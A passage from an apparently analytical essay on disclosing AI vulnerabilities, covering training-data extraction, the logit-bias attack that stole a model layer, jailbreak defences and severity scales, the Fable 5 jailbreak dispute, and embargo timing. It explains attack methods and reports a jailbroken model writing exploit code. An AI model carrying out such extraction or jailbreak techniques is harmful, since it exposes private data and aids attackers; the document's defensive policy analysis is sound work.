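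People who tried the attack after publication got mixed results. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused the request. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test that found no leak through OpenAI's own programming interface, but in which a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud still broke off into random text that may or may not have been training data. Mondaq's *ChatGPT leaking data* describes a December 2023 test in which the attack still worked in some cases. These checks were informal, but they suggest that a mitigation may not reach every service that hosts a model at the same time.

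The Nasr team's measurements show why refusal training would not have removed the memorised text. They took the 1,000 longest passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had revealed and gave it the beginning of each. It completed the last part exactly in 3.5% of cases. A closely related model with less chatbot training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, did so in 75%. Chatbot training had apparently hidden ChatGPT's memorised text without removing it.

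Repetition in training data encourages memorisation, but removing duplicates did not prevent it in Pythia, a family of open models trained both with and without duplicates. Nasr and colleagues estimated that both versions of the larger model they tested had memorised at least 6.76 million passages, which they blamed on the coarse method used to remove duplicates. Yash More (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, found that an attacker who combined several methods could extract up to twice as much, and that removing duplicates did not prevent this increase.

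### Changing an interface: the stolen layer

Suppliers had more success against an attack that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported to OpenAI and Google. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes the attack, which recovered one layer of a hosted model's secret weights through its programming interface.

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers. It multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every possible next fragment of text. W has one row for each fragment and h columns. Vocabularies typically contain tens of thousands of fragments, but h is much smaller. In OpenAI's babbage model, it is 2,048, so every full set of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 columns. Someone who collects more than 2,048 sets finds that the additional ones can be calculated from the others, which reveals h. The same data also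 reveal W, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

The interfaces did not provide full sets of scores, but customers could reconstruct them by combining two features. One returned the probabilities of the most likely fragments, and the other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of fragments they chose. Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole layer from babbage for about $12.

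OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logit bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but customers use the feature to control a model's output. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses. Banning queries that both set logit bias and request token scores would preserve more, but the attack would still work at about ten times the price, or roughly $120 for the babbage model. Adding random noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings might leak the scores, so even changing the interface might only mitigate the attack.

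This was still an easier problem than memorisation because the attack needed an optional feature that the supplier could restrict. Memorised text can come out in ordinary conversation, which a chatbot cannot do without.

### CSET's four differences

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Securing AI*, which examined how disclosure would have to change for machine learning. The paper named four differences from ordinary software: patches would often be partial and costly, many systems would be inherently vulnerable, a weakness might affect only one user's model, and published exploits would often fail in practice.

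The claim about partial patches has held up well. In 2025 Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used to leak files, but models could still follow instructions in emails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In research by one of the two writers, combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The other two models seem to have held up better, so partial defences may still make a real difference. CSET also expected fixes to be slower. Suppliers can update a hosted filter quickly, but EchoLeak took about four months to fix.

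Because many systems would remain vulnerable, CSET expected users to do more to protect themselves, as they do when they keep running an unsupported system such as Windows XP. This makes sense for prompt injection, since a company deploying an assistant can decide whether to give it private files and access to strangers' emails. Suppliers can still do a lot, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak without customers having to install anything. Jailbreaks are different because the user is the attacker and doesn't want the safeguards to work.

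Many products now run on the same few hosted models, so weaknesses are less specific to each user than CSET expected when it imagined models that adapted to individual users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are even concerned about universal jailbreaks that work on several suppliers' models. Some attacks are still specific to one model. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, could not make the repeated-word attack work on any other commercial model they tested.

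CSET's view that exploits were mainly useful as warnings also looks outdated. It pointed to practical obstacles such as changing light and redundant sensors, which might defeat an altered image meant to fool a camera. Someone typing to a chatbot faces no such obstacles and can easily try again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These are second-hand reports in an article that argues for reform, but they describe the kind of practical use CSET had not yet seen.

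CSET recommended including working exploits in more disclosures, partly because defenders may need one to tell whether a model is vulnerable. That is still good advice for private reports, but publishing a working universal jailbreak would let malicious users use it too.

### Can suppliers fix jailbreaks?

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from Google's bounty programme. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

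Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated AI programme in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme covers attacks that leak sensitive data or alter a victim's account, but Google wants users to report unsafe content through feedback within the product. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* explains that this feedback records the user context and model version Google's staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

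Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback forms and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, which is the information a defender would need to block the class.

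Peng and colleagues provide experimental evidence that such blocking is possible. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by an input filter, and gave the defender one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write variations on the example, and the researchers trained the filter on the results together with harmless requests.

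The best version of this defence cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. It cut the rate by 93.6% for modified strategies that the defender had not seen, such as those with another layer of encoding. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% without the generated variations and 1.3% with them. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the test may understate the increase because the harmless training and test requests came from the same collection of conversations.

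After a 93.6% reduction, a modified attack that originally worked half the time would work about 3.2% of the time, so an attacker could still succeed after about 31 attempts on average, instead of two. Peng and colleagues also chose the modifications in advance, whereas real attackers can study the new filter and design an attack to get past it. The researchers say this possibility needs more research. They also caution that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause substantial harm, because the defender has to see an attack before learning to block it.

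Google is probably right that nobody can remove every jailbreak, but a disclosure programme only requires that the supplier can do something useful with a private report, such as training a filter on a new class of attack. The difficulty with duplicates is a reason not to pay for every report, but the supplier could still accept reports without paying for them. The argument about the user's own session is weaker, because the victims of a jailbreak are usually other people.

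### How to check that a fix works

A supplier usually checks a fix by repeating the attack to see whether it still works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. When they all fail, the supplier can find the highest success rate it cannot rule out at 95% confidence by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives a p of about 3/n for large n. If 300 attempts all fail, the supplier can rule out only success rates above about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail.

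A supplier that tries one prompt 300 times learns only about that prompt. Trying 300 prompts drawn at random from a large set of variations gives an estimate of the average for the set. Even if none of them works, up to about 1% of the variations might still work every time, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it or share it.

The calculation covers only the kinds of attack the supplier tries. Before the repeated-word attack, standard tests made ChatGPT appear about 50 times more private than any earlier model. More runs of those tests would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the problem. So the original finder and other skilled testers should repeat the reported attack and also try other ways to defeat a new safeguard.

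A supplier should also run the attack on the old and new systems under the same conditions, if it still can. If the model version or settings differ, it may be measuring those differences instead of the effect of the fix. Google says that even a well-written report with a clear video may not be enough for its staff to reproduce a problem, because related models respond differently and their tuning changes over time. The supplier should also test harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would pass any test made up only of attacks.

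### Open-weight models

These remedies work best when the supplier controls every running copy of the model, so they are much less effective for open-weight models. The developer can publish a filter, but anyone running their own copy can leave it out. Restricting an interface doesn't stop someone who has the weights, and removing the model from a website prevents only future downloads from that site.

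Some users of an open-weight model will want the fix. If the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a company using it in an email assistant has good reason to install a better version or disconnect the assistant from private files. This resembles ordinary patching, including the problem that some companies will act late or never hear about the fix. CSET's comparison with Windows XP fits these users well.

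A person who downloaded a model to get harmful help will keep the version that provides it. The developer can make its next model safer, but that doesn't make the old one less dangerous or remove private information from copies people already have. Nasr and colleagues sent drafts of their paper to the developers of the open models they had studied, including GPT-Neo, but anyone who had already downloaded GPT-Neo's largest version could still extract nearly a gigabyte of its training text.

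## How severity is scored, and the Fable 5 dispute

Suppliers often receive more reports than they can handle at once, so they rank them by severity. Customers use the same ratings to decide which updates to install first. Software security has a common severity scale, but it gives misleading results for jailbreaks. In June 2026, with no better scale available, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to a leading model for more than two weeks.

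### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Advisories usually give the base score. One part of it rates how easy the attack is, based on whether it works over the internet and whether it requires special conditions, an account or some action by the victim. The other part rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical.

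In version 3.1, which many databases still use, each kind of damage gets a value of 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If the damage stays within the vulnerable system, its contribution to the score is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

and the ease of attack adds up to about 3.9. Take an attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by the victim, and that exposes all the data without altering anything. It scores 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5, the same score that the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak. If all three kinds of damage are zero, the whole score is zero, however easy the attack.

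If a user jailbreaks a chatbot and gets help writing ransomware, this does none of the three kinds of damage, so the score is 0. A scorer could argue that bypassing a safeguard is a loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 5.3 for a partial loss or 7.5 for a total one. But then a jailbreak that produced rude jokes could get the same score as one that produced ransomware, because the formula measures damage to the system and doesn't count harm to the ransomware's victims. Version 4.0, released in 2023, adds ratings for damage to other systems and an optional note on human safety. These additions work better for a hacked factory controller that could injure a worker than for a chatbot whose user commits a crime elsewhere.

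CVSS also doesn't account for what attackers could do without the vulnerability. It rarely needs to, because if a file server has only one vulnerability, fixing it protects the files. Fixing a jailbreak achieves much less if the user can get the same help from a search engine or a rival chatbot. The severity of a jailbreak therefore depends on what help is available elsewhere as well as on the model.

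### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, and Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic deliberately set these filters to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

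Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal teams tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

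Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the released model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. US officials heard about this within days of the launch. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic mentions only the Amazon researchers in its account.

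At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

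The directive was an export control, a legal restriction on who may receive a technology. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality.

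On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The 99% covers only that technique, not variations on it. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

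Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. CAISI is a testing body within the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), published in Fortune, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

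### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government cited national security. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access to the model. Officials' worry was understandable, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and a team that had found one way past them might find others.

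Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, already known and fairly simple. It complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It complied, but argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

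Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic therefore placed the behaviour in the safety margin, among requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution.

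The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because an attacker could try it on harder targets. To find out whether the technique unlocked more of the model's ability, testers would need to use it on vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its account doesn't describe such a test. Anthropic was also judging its own product while that product was off the market.

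The research organisation FAR.AI later provided some independent evidence by testing, under identical conditions, how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but broke two rival models for under $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were comparatively strong. But FAR.AI published the results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new filter, and a search for universal jailbreaks cannot show how serious a narrow one was.

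The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on what Amazon demonstrated, but doesn't settle what else the technique could have done. On 26 June, CNAS called the severity contested and argued that the government needed a standing process for such cases. CNAS proposed rating jailbreaks by how many kinds of request they work on, whether they work in long automated tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

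### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said it was drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls this a significant development and says AI developers had reached a conclusion that people who manage software vulnerabilities reached years earlier. In July Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

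The level depends on scores for four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the useful part.
- *Breadth of capability gain* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
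- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public method gets the full score. A method gets 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker a great deal of help but requires days of prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

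If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the scorer can raise but never lower. SecurityBrief UK reports that the highest totals fall in CJS-4. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising the level: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; no fix will be available soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

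Adding the scores makes sense if each one works like a logarithm. Risk is roughly how much the jailbreak helps, multiplied by the number of tasks it helps with and by the chance that an attacker can obtain it and make it work. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a scale that adds scores can represent factors that multiply. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit" and says that each level is several times more serious than the last. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. One drawback of adding is that a zero on one axis doesn't make the total zero, as it would with multiplication. The separate rule for zero capability gain corrects this for the most important axis.

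### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. This framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

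The framework also has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attack ability similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity without redesign |
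| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by a highly knowledgeable person | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look up the technique and use it |

According to Tom's Hardware, the axis scores are added together, with capability gain acting as both a floor and a ceiling. Simple addition would give a jailbreak with no capability gain but top marks on the other axes 9 points out of 12. Presumably, the ceiling stops such a jailbreak from getting a high rating, and the floor stops one with a large capability gain from getting a low rating merely because it is narrow and hard to use. The final ratings run from low to critical. A score of 0 means that ordinary measures, such as platform policies and existing security ratings, should deal with the jailbreak, though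 it may still be harmful.

The framework is very similar to Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware suspects that Anthropic helped to write it but found no confirmation.

An invented example shows where the two scales might differ. Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account spends a week looking for a jailbreak and finds a single prompt that makes a model plan expert-level intrusions and, separately, write malware. A novice could paste in the prompt and leave the model to do the rest. The researcher tells only the developer. These scores are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic or the Forum:

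| Axis | CJS | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 (maximum) | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | High | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | High | 3 |
| Ease of discovery while secret | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Ease of discovery once public | Maximum | 3 |

The method scores 0 for discoverability on the CJS scale while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The Forum's framework seems to consider how hard the method is to find, and a week's work with an ordinary account is not very hard. Confidentiality reduces the immediate danger, but someone else could still find the prompt independently. Under the CJS rule, the developer may also give the report lower priority because the researcher kept the method confidential.

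If a freely available model could do the same work a year later without a jailbreak, the method's capability gain would be zero. It would then be rated CJS-0, and the Forum's ceiling would also put it at the bottom of the Forum's scale, even if the prompt still worked perfectly.

### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates this effect with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell then, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS base score, by contrast, is still 10, because the damage to an unpatched server is the same as it was in 2021.

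A moving baseline helps a developer avoid wasting time and frustrating users by blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere. The Forum's example is a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds little unless the model can mount a better attack than those on sale. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents a rival scale, from 0 to 10, whose formula has no term for what attackers could already do. This avoids arguments about the baseline, but a jailbreak would keep its high score even after it stopped adding anything.

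It is hard to decide what belongs in the baseline. If the two rival models that FAR.AI's testers broke count as existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what an attacker already has, so it scores lower because other developers protected their models badly. Each developer could correctly say that a jailbreak of its model added little to what was already available, while the total help available to criminals kept growing. As the baseline rises, an attack that would have seemed extraordinary in 2026 could score 0 in 2028.

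Attackers also differ in what they already have, so a jailbreak that turned a teenager into a serious threat might not help a government hacking team at all. Anthropic gives its top score to jailbreaks that help experts, which makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks but could understate harm from a large number of less skilled people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question that common industry practices might help resolve. The new framework provides a common practice, but scorers still have to choose which tools and attackers to compare.

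### Developers scoring their own jailbreaks

The developer is usually best equipped to score severity, because it can run the model without safeguards, examine its logs and see whether anyone else has used the technique. But it also has a reason to give a low score, especially if a high one might lead the government to shut the product down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreak reports by opaque rubrics, and call on developers to publish them. Anthropic's draft provides a public rubric for cyber jailbreaks, and the company has opened a programme for reporting them.

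A published rubric still leaves a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's rule against lowering the provisional level prevents one kind of bias, but a scorer who puts capability gain at zero ends the process before the rule applies. The size of that gain was the central question in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests a gain of zero or close to it, while an official who thought the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities would choose a much higher number. Both sides could have used the scale to see exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed a test to settle it.

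Someone other than the developer could run that test. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on models across the industry. A second scorer is useful even when the supplier is careful. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the National Vulnerability Database did, so suppliers do not always give the lower score.

### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

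Neither scale covers chemical or biological misuse, so a universal jailbreak that helped with both hacking and making a pathogen would be rated only for the hacking. Extending the scales would require more than changing the examples, because nobody can safely run a comparable test by asking novices to build a biological weapon. For vulnerability finding, a scorer can run other models and scanners on the same code and compare the results within hours.

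Breadth may also matter less there. A narrow jailbreak that helped with one especially dangerous pathogen could be worse than a broad one that helped with dozens of minor tasks. Anthropic's scorer could raise the level in an equivalent cyber case, but would be using discretion rather than the rubric.

### One score for repairs and for government action

A developer wants to know which jailbreak its staff should work on first, while a government deciding whether to intervene wants to know how much harm is likely, whether the developer is already dealing with it, and what the public would lose from an intervention. In the Fable 5 case, it was reasonable for Anthropic to train a better filter even if the jailbreak was minor, but recalling the model needed a much stronger justification.

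One of Anthropic's reasons for raising a jailbreak's CJS level is that no fix will be available soon, and this shows how the two purposes can conflict. A government might reasonably treat such a jailbreak as more serious because the danger will last longer. But the higher level also moves it up the repair queue, ahead of jailbreaks that staff could fix within hours. CNAS suggests matching responses to levels of risk, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful whichever model the attackers used.

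Software security has dealt with similar problems by using several measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, which CVSS base scores do not measure. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC helped develop, replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as acting immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. The questions differ for suppliers, organisations that run the software, and coordinators.

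According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an incident's severity by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Governments often have to act before there are consequences to measure, so they would still need an estimate of the danger. On 12 June, a useful estimate would have included the score on each axis, who had reproduced the technique, which weaker models they had compared, and how confident they were that the technique could not do more.

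## How long a flaw should stay secret

Organisations that report weaknesses in other people's software disagree about how long to keep them secret. Their published limits range from 30 to 120 days, and OpenAI doesn't set one.

An embargo leaves users exposed to a danger they haven't heard about, so it needs a justification. The usual one makes four assumptions:

- Attackers probably don't know about the flaw, so publishing it would tell them something new.
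- A fix will arrive before the embargo ends.
- Users will install the fix.
- The supplier needs a deadline, because otherwise it could leave the flaw unfixed for as long as everyone kept quiet.

If attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. If no fix arrives, users are no safer on publication day than when the embargo began. If a fix arrives but users don't install it, the published details help attackers to target them. The need for a deadline is a reason to end the embargo on a fixed date, even when the supplier asks for more time.

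### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Security researchers use the term "rediscovery" for when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else has already found. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 vulnerability records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. In 340 cases, or 12.7%, at least two parties had independently reported the same vulnerability. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

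These figures come from a revision published three months after the first version. The researchers had initially trusted Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice. They then checked the records by hand, and the revised rates were about three percentage points lower for both browsers.

The true rates are probably higher than the revised ones. Few people report a flaw that is already public, so the data mostly cover the time before a patch comes out. Criminals don't report the flaws they find. The records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

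The research organisation RAND studied a very different sample in the same year. Its announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), uses "zero-day" for a vulnerability that the supplier doesn't yet know about. According to the security company Flashpoint, RAND estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of these vulnerabilities and their public disclosure. Herr and colleagues report RAND's finding that outsiders rediscovered only 5.76% of them in a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

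Both results could be right. Browsers attract many bounty hunters who use similar tools, and Herr and colleagues counted cases in which Google's automated testing and an outsider found the same flaw. RAND's vulnerabilities came from a private collection of exploits, and people are more likely to keep an exploit if they expect nobody else to find the flaw. Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd also suggest that flaws that are easier to find are rediscovered more often. Its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe vulnerabilities and 28.1% for the next level down.

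A low rediscovery rate doesn't settle whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Herr (2017) pointed out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that it has two possible explanations. Flaws may be hard to find, which would make keeping one secret fairly safe. Or software may contain so many flaws that two people searching it rarely find the same one, and fixing any single flaw would then protect users only a little.

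### Does fixing flaws use them up?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at the same rate for years, however many its developers fix. If they do, an attacker who loses one vulnerability to a patch can use another, while each announcement of a vulnerability endangers users who are slow to install the patch.

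Andy Ozment replied with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder for just under 8% of vulnerabilities, so honest researchers do sometimes find flaws that someone else would have found. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of vulnerability reports for the OpenBSD operating system. They found strong statistical evidence that vulnerabilities present at the start of that period were being reported less often over time. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other software may improve more slowly or not at all.

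Rescorla's argument therefore seems too pessimistic for well-maintained software, but it is a good reason not to expect much from any single fix. The benefits of depletion also take years to arrive, so they are little help in choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day embargo.

### Do deadlines and patches work?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly suppliers released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. Disclosure made a supplier that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day.

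The vulnerabilities were not published at random, so some of the difference could reflect the kind of vulnerability that becomes public. The study also measured the effect of publication, while a deadline is only a threat to publish. Still, a supplier that hurries to fix a flaw once customers know about it has a good reason to finish before they find out.

CERT/CC doubts that ever shorter deadlines would keep producing faster patches. It thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit "won't realistically help the problem". But it also rejects keeping a flaw secret until a fix exists, because frustrated researchers would then publish on their own to force the supplier to act.

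Even a patch released quickly may take a long time to reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has released a fix but the companies that build on its product haven't yet included it in theirs. For example, if a chip maker fixes its driver, phone owners are still exposed until the phone maker sends them an update.

Project Zero has tried two ways to deal with this. Since 2021, when a supplier fixes a flaw within the 90 days, the team has waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the supplier's name, the affected product and the date the deadline expires. A phone maker that sees its chip supplier on the list can ask when to expect a fix. Attackers can see that the product has a flaw, but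 not where in the product it is.

Willis (2021) argued that Project Zero's technical publications help defenders more than attackers. He based this on the team's experience in defensive work and acknowledged others' concerns about opportunistic attacks soon after publication. His account is informed testimony, but it doesn't measure how many users suffer those attacks.

### A simple model of the trade-off

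Suppose other people find a secret flaw at a constant rate λ per day. The probability that at least one of them finds it within T days is

1 − e^(−λT)

If the probability that someone else rediscovers a flaw within 90 days is 10%, the probability within 30 days is about 3.5%. If it is 60% within 90 days, it is about 26% within 30. Shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 therefore prevents far more rediscoveries during the embargo when the rate is high.

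The disadvantage of a shorter embargo is that fewer users will have the fix when the details come out. For example, a product might have a million users, of whom 30% would still lack the fix after 30 days and 10% after 90 days. In a simple model, anyone who rediscovers the flaw during the embargo attacks every user. Otherwise, criminals wait for publication and attack everyone without the fix. The expected share of users attacked is then P + (1 − P)u, where P is the probability of rediscovery during the embargo and u is the share of users without the fix at publication.

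| Chance of rediscovery in 90 days | Expected victims with a 90-day embargo | Expected victims with a 30-day embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190,000 | 324,000 |
| 60% | 640,000 | 484,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions exaggerate the danger on both sides. But they show that the better choice can change with the rediscovery rate, and that much also depends on who rediscovers the flaw. If only half the people who find it are criminals, the shorter embargo's advantage in the 60% case falls from about 156,000 victims to about 32,000. If the supplier has no fix ready on day 30, publication exposes all one million users.

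A constant rate of rediscovery doesn't fit Herr and colleagues' data very well. For Android, 21.9% of vulnerabilities had a second finder within a year. At a constant rate, about 2% would have had one in the first month, but 13.9% did. Chrome shows a similar pattern, probably because the easiest flaws are found again quickly. In both products, more than 60% of a year's rediscoveries happened in the first month. Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would therefore have prevented fewer than 40% of the rediscoveries within those 90 days, compared with more than half in the constant-rate examples.

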